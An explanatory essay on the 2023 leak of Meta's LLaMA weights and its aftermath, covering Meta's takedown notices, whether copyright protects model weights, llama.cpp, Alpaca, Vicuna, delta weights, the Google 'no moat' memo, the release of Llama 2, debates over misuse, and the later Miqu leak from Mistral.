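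Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, was an early downloader. In an interview transcript that he posted as shawwn, he recalled that the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, he found the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and he could download the model from Meta's own servers at 220 megabytes per second, fast enough to get all four models in about 18 minutes. Presser shared the discovery on Twitter, and Meta disabled the link within two hours. He then put a copy of the files on a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and assumed that thousands of people got LLaMA that way.

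Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and told The Verge that they matched. Other researchers who had downloaded the leaked copy also said it was genuine.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied this, and refused to answer The Verge's questions about whether the files were authentic and where they had come from. In a statement to the press, it acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but did not say whether anyone had succeeded. It added that its release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness".

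### The weakness of a wide gate

Meta's announcement set no limit on the number of approved recipients, and a leak becomes much more likely as that number grows. If each recipient independently had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be about 0.4 per cent with four recipients (the number of institutions that had the larger versions of GPT-2), 63 per cent with 1,000 and 95 per cent with 3,000. To keep the risk at 5 per cent with 3,000 recipients, Meta would have needed each recipient's chance of leaking to be about one in 58,000.

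Nobody knows the real chance per person, and it surely varies. The files may also leak through a recipient's careless colleague or hacked computer, and vetting the applicant does little to prevent that.

Meta could probably have traced the leaked copy to an applicant. Presser assumed that the company had generated a separate link for each approved person and kept a list, so it only had to look up the link in the torrent. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in a unique identifier meant to catch leakers. But a match would identify the person who received the link, who may not have posted the files. Meta has not publicly named anyone.

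If the leaker had deleted the link, Meta could have traced the copy only by having marked the weights themselves. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of checks for AI systems, suggests giving valuable weights a digital signature, similar to a watermark, and cites a method from 2019. In principle, a company could give each recipient a copy with a different signature, hidden in tiny changes to the weights. If Di Ferrante's two sets of files were identical, LLaMA had no such individual marks. Marks might have deterred the leaker, but fine-tuning or quantisation might have weakened them, and they would not have reversed the leak.

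### The argument over harm that week

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called the release of such models a terrible idea. Two U.S. senators repeated the worry about spammers in a letter that June. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had a broader concern. He wrote that nobody knew everything these models could do, so each widely available model created another chance that someone would find a dangerous ability in it.

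Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers sceptical of such warnings, replied that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time but that there seemed to be no documented cases. They excluded cheating by students and AI-written spam on websites because those uses are not intended to cause harm, so their claim is narrower than it sounds. It was also early to look for such cases, and competent fraudsters have no reason to document their methods.

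The leaked files were of little use to most people at first. LLaMA continued whatever text it was given and had not been trained, as ChatGPT had, to answer questions. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, pointed out that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. Many who did run LLaMA thought it was bad. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the model pick unlikely words too often and did nothing to stop it repeating itself. After changing them, he found the model close to GPT-3 and got it to write a detailed autobiography of a Star Trek character.

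Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one. He acknowledged that criminals might connect a model to a telephone and have it cheat old people out of their savings all day, but he thought most of them lacked the talent and patience for such misuse. Di Ferrante thought open models were a net good because they kept OpenAI and a few others from being the only companies able to offer the technology.

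Other supporters of open access argued that outsiders have to test models widely to find their flaws and develop safeguards. This is a good argument for sharing weights but a weaker one for the leak, because Meta was already offering LLaMA to researchers for this purpose. The leak mainly helped people whom Meta had rejected, had not yet answered or would never have considered. This was still a real benefit, because some of them were capable programmers with no institutional affiliation.

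Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, thought that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. Meta's access controls had not prevented all misuse either. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that the software engineer Alfredo Ortega, who said that he had downloaded his copy legitimately, turned LLaMA 13B into a chatbot on Discord, and users got it to produce hate speech.

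Biderman also worried that if people did not respect a company's good-faith attempt to share its work, others would find it harder to release anything. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak.

### Meta's takedown notices

Meta soon asked websites to remove copies. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, posted a staff notice saying that Meta had requested the removal of a user's LLaMA model, and he warned users not to upload the weights. The user's page went offline. Vice attributed the notice to GitHub, but it more likely came from Hugging Face.

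In a letter dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's project. A contractor, OpSec Online, sent the letter under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), claiming that Meta owned the copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA and that most copies of the project infringed them too. Because there were more than a hundred copies, GitHub applied the request to all of them and disabled 403 repositories, including Presser's. By Presser's account, his project was a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere. Disabling it made LLaMA harder to find but did not affect the torrent or the storage service.

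The user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider article. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* states that GitHub waits 10 to 14 days, then restores the material unless the copyright owner has started legal action. Meta apparently did not sue, and GitHub restored the project.

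Some lawyers found it ironic that Meta was relying on copyright, since it had trained LLaMA on other people's copyrighted work without permission. Presser had created Books3, one of the collections that Touvron and colleagues list as sources of LLaMA's training data.

### Whether copyright protects weights

Meta's decision not to sue left open whether it owned a copyright in LLaMA's weights. Copyright protects original works by human authors. Engineers choose the training data, the network's design and a few dozen settings, but they do not write the weights and cannot predict them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) concluded that weights are probably not copyrightable in the United States.

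A company could reply that choosing the data and directing the training is enough to make it the author of the weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats this as an open question. Companies can also point out that copyright still protects ordinary software after a compiler has translated it into numbers that people can't read. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* mentions this comparison, but it is not very close, because a compiler translates something that a person has written, and there is no human-written version of LLaMA's weights.

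The second objection is that weights are functional. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not a method of doing something. A novelist can describe a storm in many ways, but a weight of 0.32 would not do the same job with a different value. According to the Wolters Kluwer article, this objection is harder to overcome than the lack of an author, at least in European law, where the Court of Justice has held that an expression dictated by its technical function is not original.

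US authorities have recently confirmed that copyright requires a human author, but they have not applied this rule to model weights. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office published a report on AI and authorship. According to a lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*, the Office's position is that a work may be protected if a human was involved in creating it, but not otherwise. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register a work made by his AI system. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026, and the law firm Finnegan noted that this leaves the human author requirement intact. Thaler's case was about a machine's output, and Meta could argue that its engineers were far more involved in making LLaMA.

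A Chinese court has dealt directly with model weights. Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turns users' photos and videos into cartoons. It sued the company behind a rival app, B612, over a very similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models nearly identical in design and in some of their numerical data, and the defendant offered no evidence of substantial differences. On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a ruling for Douyin under the law against unfair competition, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) records that the court found no copyright infringement. China's Supreme People's Court listed the dispute as a typical case that September, according to China IP Law Update's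 *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). Other Chinese courts are therefore likely to follow the ruling.

The Chinese approach suits a company whose competitor has copied its model, but it would probably be less useful against someone like Presser, who gave LLaMA away and had no competing product.

The European Union also has a separate database right, which lasts 15 years and protects substantial investment in collecting or presenting data. The Wolters Kluwer article argues that weights might qualify. The main difficulty is that the investment must go into gathering material that already exists, whereas training seems to create new numbers. Only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so the American company that sent the notice to GitHub could not have relied on it.

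Whether weights contain copies of the works used in training is also unsettled, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that the American statute does not answer the question. But if LLaMA's weights did contain copies of books, the copyright in those books would belong to their authors or publishers, and it would give Meta no claim against people who shared the model.

Meta also had a contract with each approved recipient, and whoever leaked the model presumably broke it. But as Henderson and Lemley point out, a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and those who downloaded LLaMA from the torrent had no agreement with Meta. Some American courts will also not enforce a promise not to copy material that copyright law leaves free to copy, even against someone who made that promise.

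A takedown notice can work even when the sender's legal right is doubtful, because many people would rather comply than risk a lawsuit. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* describes a later example, in which the free-software project Heretic removed all its models derived from Meta's Llama family after a contractor for Meta sent it a legal notice.

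## What developers, Meta and lawmakers did after the LLaMA leak

Volunteers and university teams built extensively on LLaMA in the ten weeks after Meta announced it on 24 February 2023. By mid-March it could run very slowly on a phone, and by the end of the month two academic teams had turned it into chatbots for a few hundred dollars each. In May a memo became public in which a Google engineer warned that such work would overtake Google and OpenAI. Two senators demanded an explanation from Meta in June, and in July Meta published LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to download.

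### llama.cpp and the first week

Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, published llama.cpp on 10 March, a week after the leak. He aimed to run LLaMA with 4-bit weights on a MacBook's ordinary processor.

A language model uses all its weights for every token it writes, so the computer has to hold them in memory and read them each time. At 2 bytes per weight, the 7B model takes up 13.48 GB. That leaves little room for anything else on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and doesn't fit on one with 8 GB. Willison (2023) reported in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that Gerganov's 4-bit version of the 7B model took up about 4 GB, and the 4-bit 13B model just under 8 GB.

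The smaller file also made the model faster. A modern processor can do the arithmetic for one token quickly, so the speed depends mostly on how fast it can read the weights from memory, which it must do for every token. A laptop that reads 100 GB per second could read the 13.48 GB file about 7 times a second and the 4 GB file 25 times, so its maximum speed would rise from about 7 tokens per second to 25. The model lost some accuracy, but llama.cpp's developers later found the loss to be small.

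Willison had the 7B model running on his laptop the same night and the 13B model the next morning. He had expected to wait a few more years to do this. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023), he listed what other people did over the next three days. Artem Andreenko ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, at 10 seconds per token. At that speed, a 100-token answer would have taken 17 minutes. The model was slow because its weights did not quite fit in memory, so the machine kept fetching parts from slower storage. A developer called cocktailpeanut released Dalai, which installed and started LLaMA with two short commands. On 13 March, Anish Thite got the model working on a phone at 26 seconds per token. A day later, an older phone generated one token per second.

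### Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA could still only continue a text. ChatGPT users could ask for a poem about pandas, but LLaMA users had to type "Here is a poem about pandas:" and hope the model would continue with one. On 13 March a team at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B that followed instructions.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 human-written instructions and answers. They prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, with a few of these at a time to generate similar ones, producing 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight data-centre GPUs, for less than $100. Alpaca therefore combined Meta's weights with distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its service to develop competing models,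 and Stanford gave this as one reason for barring commercial use of Alpaca.

In a blind comparison, five of the students who built Alpaca preferred its answers 90 times and those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 89 times. With 179 comparisons, chance can shift the result by about 7 percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a modest gap. Each comparison covered a single question and answer, often for an everyday task such as writing an email. The developers of Vicuna, a rival chatbot, later objected that any good chatbot handles such questions well enough that people have trouble telling them apart. Taori and colleagues, who developed Alpaca, acknowledged that their test was limited and that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which the city had not been since 1974.

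Stanford put a demonstration of Alpaca online and soon took it down, citing the hosting costs and the weakness of its content filters. According to a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, one researcher, Moussa Doumbouya, had got it to produce instructions for disposing of a dead body and comments supporting Hitler's views. He told colleagues that distributing the technology would be like "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store".

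Vicuna followed on 30 March. LMSYS, a group with members from Berkeley and four other universities, made it by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and posted on a website called ShareGPT. These were longer than Stanford's examples and often went back and forth several times. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), fine-tuning LLaMA 13B took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300.

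LMSYS used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to score the chatbots. It gave GPT-4 two chatbots' answers to each of 80 questions and asked it to score each answer out of 10. Vicuna got 638 points in total and ChatGPT got 693, so LMSYS advertised "90%* ChatGPT Quality" and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote.

The footnote was fair. Plain LLaMA 13B, which had no training in answering questions, got 513 of the 800 possible points, so by the same reasoning it already had about three quarters of ChatGPT's quality. GPT-4 also seems to have scored each answer relative to the one it was paired with, since Vicuna got 704 points against Alpaca but only 638 against ChatGPT. LMSYS admitted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

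Vicuna's fine-tuning took 192 GPU-hours, while LMSYS gives about 135,000 for Meta's original training of LLaMA 13B, or 700 times as many.

### Delta weights

Stanford published Alpaca's training data and code at once but held back the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that anyone who downloaded Alpaca would in effect have received LLaMA. Taori and colleagues asked Meta for guidance. Stanford then released what it called a "weight diff", a file of the kind now usually known as delta weights. For each weight in the model, the file contains only the change:

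delta = Alpaca − LLaMA

The published file contains the difference between each weight in Alpaca and the same weight in LLaMA. If a weight is 0.20 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Alpaca, the file contains 0.03. Anyone who has LLaMA can add these differences to its weights to get Alpaca. The differences alone don't produce readable text. The file is about as large as a full model because fine-tuning changes nearly every weight a little.

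Releasing only the delta formally respected Meta's licence. Stanford gave out none of LLaMA's weights, only people who already had them could use the delta, and commercial use remained forbidden. But the delta works equally well with a copy of LLaMA from Meta or from the torrent, and nobody checked which one a user had. If LLaMA had not leaked, only approved researchers could have assembled Alpaca. The method could also expose LLaMA itself. Anyone who has both the finished Alpaca and the delta can subtract the delta to recover LLaMA, so a single user who posted the finished model would have undone Stanford's precaution.

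Eric Wang's alpaca-lora project made the published part far smaller. It trained a LoRA, a small add-on file of a type people already used with image models, within hours on one gaming graphics card. A LoRA leaves each large table of weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables. In LLaMA 7B, a typical large table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 hold 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer. People could share such a file by email, but they still needed LLaMA to use it.

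### Which projects needed the leak

The table lists the main projects of those weeks. The dates for GPT4All, Cerebras-GPT, Koala and Open Assistant come from the Google memo and may be slightly wrong, because the memo dates llama.cpp eight days too late and Vicuna eleven days too early.

| Date (2023) | Project | What it added | Use of LLaMA's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | llama.cpp | Running LLaMA on a laptop | None in the code, but users needed a copy |
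| 12 March | Dalai | Simple installation | None in the code, but users needed a copy |
| 13 March | Alpaca | Following instructions | Yes, probably with Meta's approval |
| 25 March | GPT4All | A chatbot, and several models in one place | Yes, source unclear |
| 28 March | Cerebras-GPT | Open models trained from scratch | None |
| 30 March | Vicuna | Longer conversations | Yes, possibly with Meta's approval |
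| 3 April | Koala | A comparison with ChatGPT by human judges | Yes, possibly with Meta's approval |
| 15 April | Open Assistant | A public dataset for training chatbots | In one version; another used the open model Pythia |

The university projects would probably have happened without the leak. Stanford thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA and asked for its advice, which a team using a pirated copy would have been very unlikely to do. LMSYS did not explain where it got its files, but its members worked at the kind of institution Meta had invited to apply for access.

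Hobbyists seem to have relied mainly on the leaked weights. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta gave LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. If both figures cover the same period, Meta approved at most one request in 25. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Willison recalled that in practice people got the weights from the torrent link on Meta's GitHub page. Replicate's *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023) listed a "ridiculous amount of stuff" that people had built by 18 March, although Meta had not released the weights widely.

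llama.cpp is somewhere in between. One programmer with official access could have written it, but a few thousand researchers, many with GPUs at work, would have had little use for a program that squeezes LLaMA onto a laptop. The leak gave it an audience, and the audience supplied the phone versions and the installers.

### The Google memo

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI could win against this activity. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, dates the memo to early April, but the published text mentions events up to 15 April, so Sernau must have finished or revised it after that. An anonymous person shared it on a public Discord server, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

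Sernau wrote that the leak had given outsiders their "first really capable foundation model". A LoRA for it cost about $100 to train, and improvements could be stacked, so one person could teach the model to follow instructions and another could then add dialogue. He expected many people improving a small model every day to overtake a company that occasionally retrained a giant one. He wrote that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and that customers would not pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good. He wanted Google to publish some small models itself.

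SemiAnalysis published the memo but disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he believed the memo was real but rejected its conclusions.

Sernau relied heavily on tests in which people or GPT-4 compared answers. He called Vicuna's evaluation "suspect" but thought more of Koala's, in which human judges preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Later that month, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed why such tests mislead. The Berkeley researchers, who included one of Koala's makers, fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly of ChatGPT's answers. About 70 paid raters then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70 per cent of the best imitation's answers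 to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

The researchers then gave the models tests with known answers, covering exam questions, factual questions and programming. Training on the broad collection of ChatGPT conversations did not improve the models' scores on any of these tests, and sometimes lowered them. The imitations had learned to open with an overview, set out a tidy list and sound confident. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation both explain a machine-learning technique in this style. ChatGPT's explanation is mostly right, but the imitation's is completely wrong, which a rater without training in the field would probably not notice. A reader of the Linux news site LWN, leromarinvit (2023), had found much the same when Koala gave 3,000 as the answer to 3 × 4 × 5.

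More imitation data hardly helped, while a larger base model helped a lot. This counts directly against Sernau's advice to favour quick fine-tuning over training from scratch. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the result to the amount of data. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and the imitation data was only roughly a thousandth of the data used in a model's original training, enough to teach LLaMA a style of answering but not the knowledge it lacked.

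The study also found that imitation worked well for a narrow task. A model trained on about 6,000 generated questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. The team did not test combinations of different improvements or use models larger than 13 billion parameters. The result also does not mean that distillation fails in general. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta trained its Glimmer models by distilling a larger model of its own.

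Sernau was right that almost anyone could now adapt a language model, and the Berkeley raters confirmed that fine-tuning made LLaMA much more pleasant to use. Open models also caught up with closed ones on several benchmarks in 2024, but they did so through Llama 3, a new base model that Meta spent heavily to train. ChatGPT was still the best-known AI product that November.

He called Meta "the one clear winner" because outsiders were improving a model Meta had designed, and the company could use their work in its own products for free.

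### Whether the leak made Meta release Llama 2

Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak. Anyone could download the weights and use them commercially, except companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Meta did not release the training data. People could now legally get a newer model and share what they made from it, so for most purposes they no longer needed the leaked copy or delta weights.

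Several writers treat the release as a consequence of the leak. Siegler, in *Meta’s Complicated AI Context*, argues that openness became Meta's strategy "retroactively", and quotes a Fast Company article that calls the leak a "twist of fate". The best evidence for this view comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He told Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. People wrote to him, Mark Zuckerberg and chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth, urging them to open the model. The messages led to weekly calls about whether to release the next version openly.

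LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of Meta's research laboratory, were in favour of giving Llama away. They thought outside developers would help it improve faster and at lower cost, while Meta was well behind its rivals. Other executives asked how the company would charge for something it had given away, and what would happen if somebody used it for hacking. Zuckerberg heard all sides and then said, according to LeCun, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

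But LeCun had wanted an open release before anything leaked. According to The New York Times, his scientists in Paris had nearly finished the model, then called Genesis, in early 2023 and asked to publish it as open source. Meta's legal and policy staff objected. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Zuckerberg that an open release could attract regulators who were already watching the company. The gated release to researchers looks like a compromise between the two camps. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* dates the decision to go open to this period, which is true of LLaMA's code but not of its weights.

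Meta also had a history of publishing models, so restricting LLaMA was a recent departure from the laboratory's habits. Fortune (2023) mentioned two earlier models, OPT-175B and Galactica, on the day Meta announced LLaMA. Meta made Galactica, a model for scientific writing, freely available in November 2022, but shut the demonstration down after three days, after scientists mocked its invented references. LeCun gave this as the reason for restricting LLaMA, writing that last time people "threw vitriol at our face".

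ChatGPT had led Meta to take generative AI seriously before the leak. Fortune (2023) reported that Zuckerberg announced a new product group for it on 27 February, four days before the torrent appeared. In 2024 he gave two further reasons for openness, neither related to the leak. The first was that Meta's business does not depend on selling access to models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. The second was that he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as Facebook had long depended on Apple's and Google's app stores.

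Meta was still sending takedown notices on 20 March, but by May LeCun was telling the New York Times that "the platform that will win will be the open one". In between, the leak had given both sides of the company's internal debate new evidence to consider. Newstead's camp had feared that the model would reach the wrong people, and it had, but the company had suffered only some bad publicity. LeCun's camp had predicted that outsiders would do useful work for free, and could now point to llama.cpp and Vicuna.

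The leak therefore probably made an open Llama 2 easier to approve, and perhaps brought it forward or widened its licence. It is less likely that Meta would have kept its models closed without the leak, given what LeCun wanted and how far behind the company was. Meta would have seen some of the demand anyway from the 100,000 requests for access. The account of how much the leak mattered also depends largely on LeCun's memory, more than a year later, of events that had proved him right. He also took credit for the commercial licence, telling Fortune (2024) that he had "advocated for this internally".

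Meta argued publicly that releasing Llama 2 would promote innovation and safety. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, quotes the company as saying that outside developers would find and fix problems "as a community". This time Meta had paid outsiders to attack the model before release and attached a policy against criminal and military use. The company later moved towards closed models, then partly back towards open ones in 2026.

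### The senators' letter

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023, during Meta's internal debate. They led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Hawley's office published the full letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

The senators complained that Meta had released a powerful model with "seemingly minimal" protections and should have known that it would spread. They put "leak" in quotation marks and noted that LeCun had described open models as key to Meta's commercial success. They also compared how LLaMA and ChatGPT responded to a request for a note pretending to be from someone's son who was in trouble and needed money. LLaMA wrote the note, while ChatGPT refused.

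That comparison was accurate but a little unfair. LLaMA was a raw research model that had not been trained to refuse requests, and people with the leaked weights could have fine-tuned any refusals away. Hawley and Blumenthal made a stronger point when they asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API, or on its own computers, instead of distributing the files. OpenAI had done something similar with some of its GPT-2 partners in 2019, though this kind of access would not have let researchers freely examine or fine-tune LLaMA's weights.

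In the letter, the senators accepted that openness lets more people find flaws and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition, and they did not call for a ban on open models. They asked Meta to answer nine sets of questions by 15 June, including how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to track the copies and whether it had changed its policies since. Goldman describes the letter but does not mention a reply. Meta released Llama 2 without vetting users 33 days after the deadline.

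### Predicted and observed misuse

Within days of the leak, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that people should rethink the risk of harm if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months. They expected few reports because finding the few people who will fall for a scam, or getting anyone to pay attention to propaganda, is harder than writing the text.

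Kapoor and Narayanan first supported this with a well-known paper claiming that Nigerian fraudsters deliberately make their emails implausible so that only the most gullible reply. Jenna Burrell, who had done years of fieldwork, told them that evidence from the field did not support this claim and that the stories had become more plausible over time. They published her correction. It weakens their example more than their argument, but if fraudsters do try to be convincing, a fluent language model is more useful to them than Kapoor and Narayanan had assumed.

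A colleague, Matt Salganik, asked whether malicious users might be harder to catch than cheating students. They answered that detectors work fairly well in the aggregate, even if they are unreliable on a single text. This is true up to a point. A detector with 95 per cent accuracy flags 5 per cent of posts when none is machine-written, and 5.9 per cent when one post in a hundred is. An analyst who knows the exact error rate can work out that 1 per cent from the difference, but if the false-alarm rate is actually 6 per cent, the estimate will be badly wrong. The method can therefore detect machine-written text when there is a lot of it, but not when there is only a little, and it can't detect any in private messages, where most fraud takes place.

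The known cases from the months after the leak are minor. They include hate speech from Alfredo Ortega's Discord chatbot and, according to the senators' letter, people using the model to create dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. Doumbouya's alarming results with Alpaca came from a researcher's tests. In November 2024 Goldman repeated Jeffrey Ladish's warning about "loads" of personalised spam and phishing, but did not report that it had come true. The prediction of a wave did badly by Kapoor and Narayanan's test.

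Goldman did mention a more serious use. Reuters had reported that month that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. Nobody had focused their warnings on such a use in the first weeks after the leak, and it may have had little to do with the leak, since Meta had by then been offering Llama models for open download for more than a year. Any harm that came to light after July 2023 is similarly hard to link to the leak, because text from LLaMA carries no mark of its origin and anyone who wanted a model without supervision could by then get a better one from Meta itself.

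Before July, a criminal could choose between a leaked model, which took some technical skill to run, and ChatGPT, which wrote better and ran in a browser. Hawley and Blumenthal pointed out in the same letter that people had already used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud.

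## Leaks by partners and releases withdrawn too late, 2023 to 2025

After LLaMA, models continued to become public against their makers' wishes, mostly through people with authorised access to the files. Stability AI's image model SDXL 0.9 leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers. Stable Diffusion had leaked in much the same way a year earlier. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral AI customer leaked a language model that the French company had never published. Microsoft released WizardLM-2 in 2024 and VibeVoice in 2025, then withdrew both. Meta's largest Llama model appeared about a day early in July 2024.

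### Mistral's Miqu

Mistral published some of its models and kept others closed. Willison noted in *Mixtral of experts* that the company's best model in December 2023, Mistral Medium, was available only through its API.

On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model with 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face. Somebody, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan that day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that the page listed the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and that people wondered whether "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". The model scored 83.5 in one user's test on EQ-Bench, which measures emotional understanding, according to TechBriefly (2024). That was close to the score of GPT-4, then the leading model.

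The upload contained only quantised files, the most precise of which used about 5 bits per weight. At that precision, 70 billion weights take up about 44 GB plus scaling factors, compared with 140 GB at 16 bits per weight.

Users spent the next three days trying to identify Miqu. In a thread started by mrfakename, several people noticed that it wrote like Mistral's models. One thought it was a "mixture of experts" (a network divided into parts, only a few of which process each token) trained on Mistral Medium's answers. Another replied that the file had no router, the component that chooses which parts to use. A third theory was that somebody had assembled it from layers of other models. The best guess in the thread was that it was an early Mistral model with Llama's design, perhaps made in a hurry to show investors. On 30 January the newsletter AI News, in *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), still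 considered it unproven whether Miqu was a leak of Mistral Medium or a distillation of it.

On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few customers. It finished the retraining on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first public model, in September 2023. Llama 2 had come out in July, so the retraining took about ten weeks at most. Mensch did not say how the model was related to Mistral Medium.

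He also said that Mistral had distributed the old model "quite openly". A handful of customers may have hundreds of employees who can access the files. Mistral avoided this risk with Mistral Medium by offering it only through an API.

Mistral made no visible attempt to remove the model. Mensch proposed an edit on its Hugging Face page, commenting that the uploader "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans for a takedown. Meta's takedown notices had failed to get rid of LLaMA, which may have influenced Mensch. He also had less to protect, since his model was four months old and he was already promising a better one.

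Some users took the leak more seriously than he did. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a thread on the same page, one asked Hugging Face to delete the model unless the uploader explained where it came from, since leaks might discourage companies from sharing their work. Others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. One person argued that Llama 2 would not exist without the LLaMA leak. That overstates the leak's role, because Meta's scientists had wanted an open release before the leak.

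Several people asked Mistral to publish the unquantised original too. In *Might consider attribution*, the discussion under Mensch's comment, one user called this demand absurd, arguing that nobody would expect a game studio to hand over its original code and artwork because somebody had reconstructed the code from the finished game. That is a fair answer to those who thought the leak obliged Mistral to publish, but the original would have been only slightly more accurate than the leaked version everyone already had.

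### What users built from Miqu

Most programs for fine-tuning and merging are designed for 16-bit weights, so users first converted Miqu back to that format. 152334H published one such conversion, which turned each 5-bit value into a 16-bit number but didn't restore the lost precision. A user in mrfakename's thread compared the result to a scan of a blurry photograph, which is still blurry but can be edited in Photoshop. When 152334H gave the 5-bit and 16-bit versions the same creative-writing prompt, their outputs began with the same words but differed before the end of the first sentence.

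152334H released the conversion under a self-written "NOMERGE" licence, which allows almost any use but requires permission to merge the weights with another model's. Hugging Face now lists 25 fine-tunes and 50 merges made from the conversion. Unless 152334H gave permission freely, most of those merges broke the licence. The licence's validity was doubtful anyway, since the weights came from Mistral and Meta.

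Some of Miqu's users openly named their source, unlike many of the people who had merged NovelAI's model. *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, the page for an enlarged version, credits Mistral for the original and Miqu Dev for the leak, and recommends Mistral's newer official models instead. Its warning that the model "should not be used by anyone" because of the leaked weights appears to be a joke, since the next words are "But seriously".

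### How a provenance test works

Mensch disclosed where Miqu came from, but a provenance test could have shown its link to Llama 2 without his help. These tests rely on the order of a network's internal units.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units. A unit combines numbers from the previous layer using its own row of weights and passes on the result. Swapping two units along with all their connections does not change the layer's output, just as reordering the terms of a sum does not change the total. The order of the units depends on the random start of training, and fine-tuning leaves it unchanged, which is why merging works only for models with a common ancestor.

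Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the two models' weights are independent, as they are when each model has its own random start. The test then goes through these steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models and compare every unit's row of weights in one with every row in the other. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows with identical proportions and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
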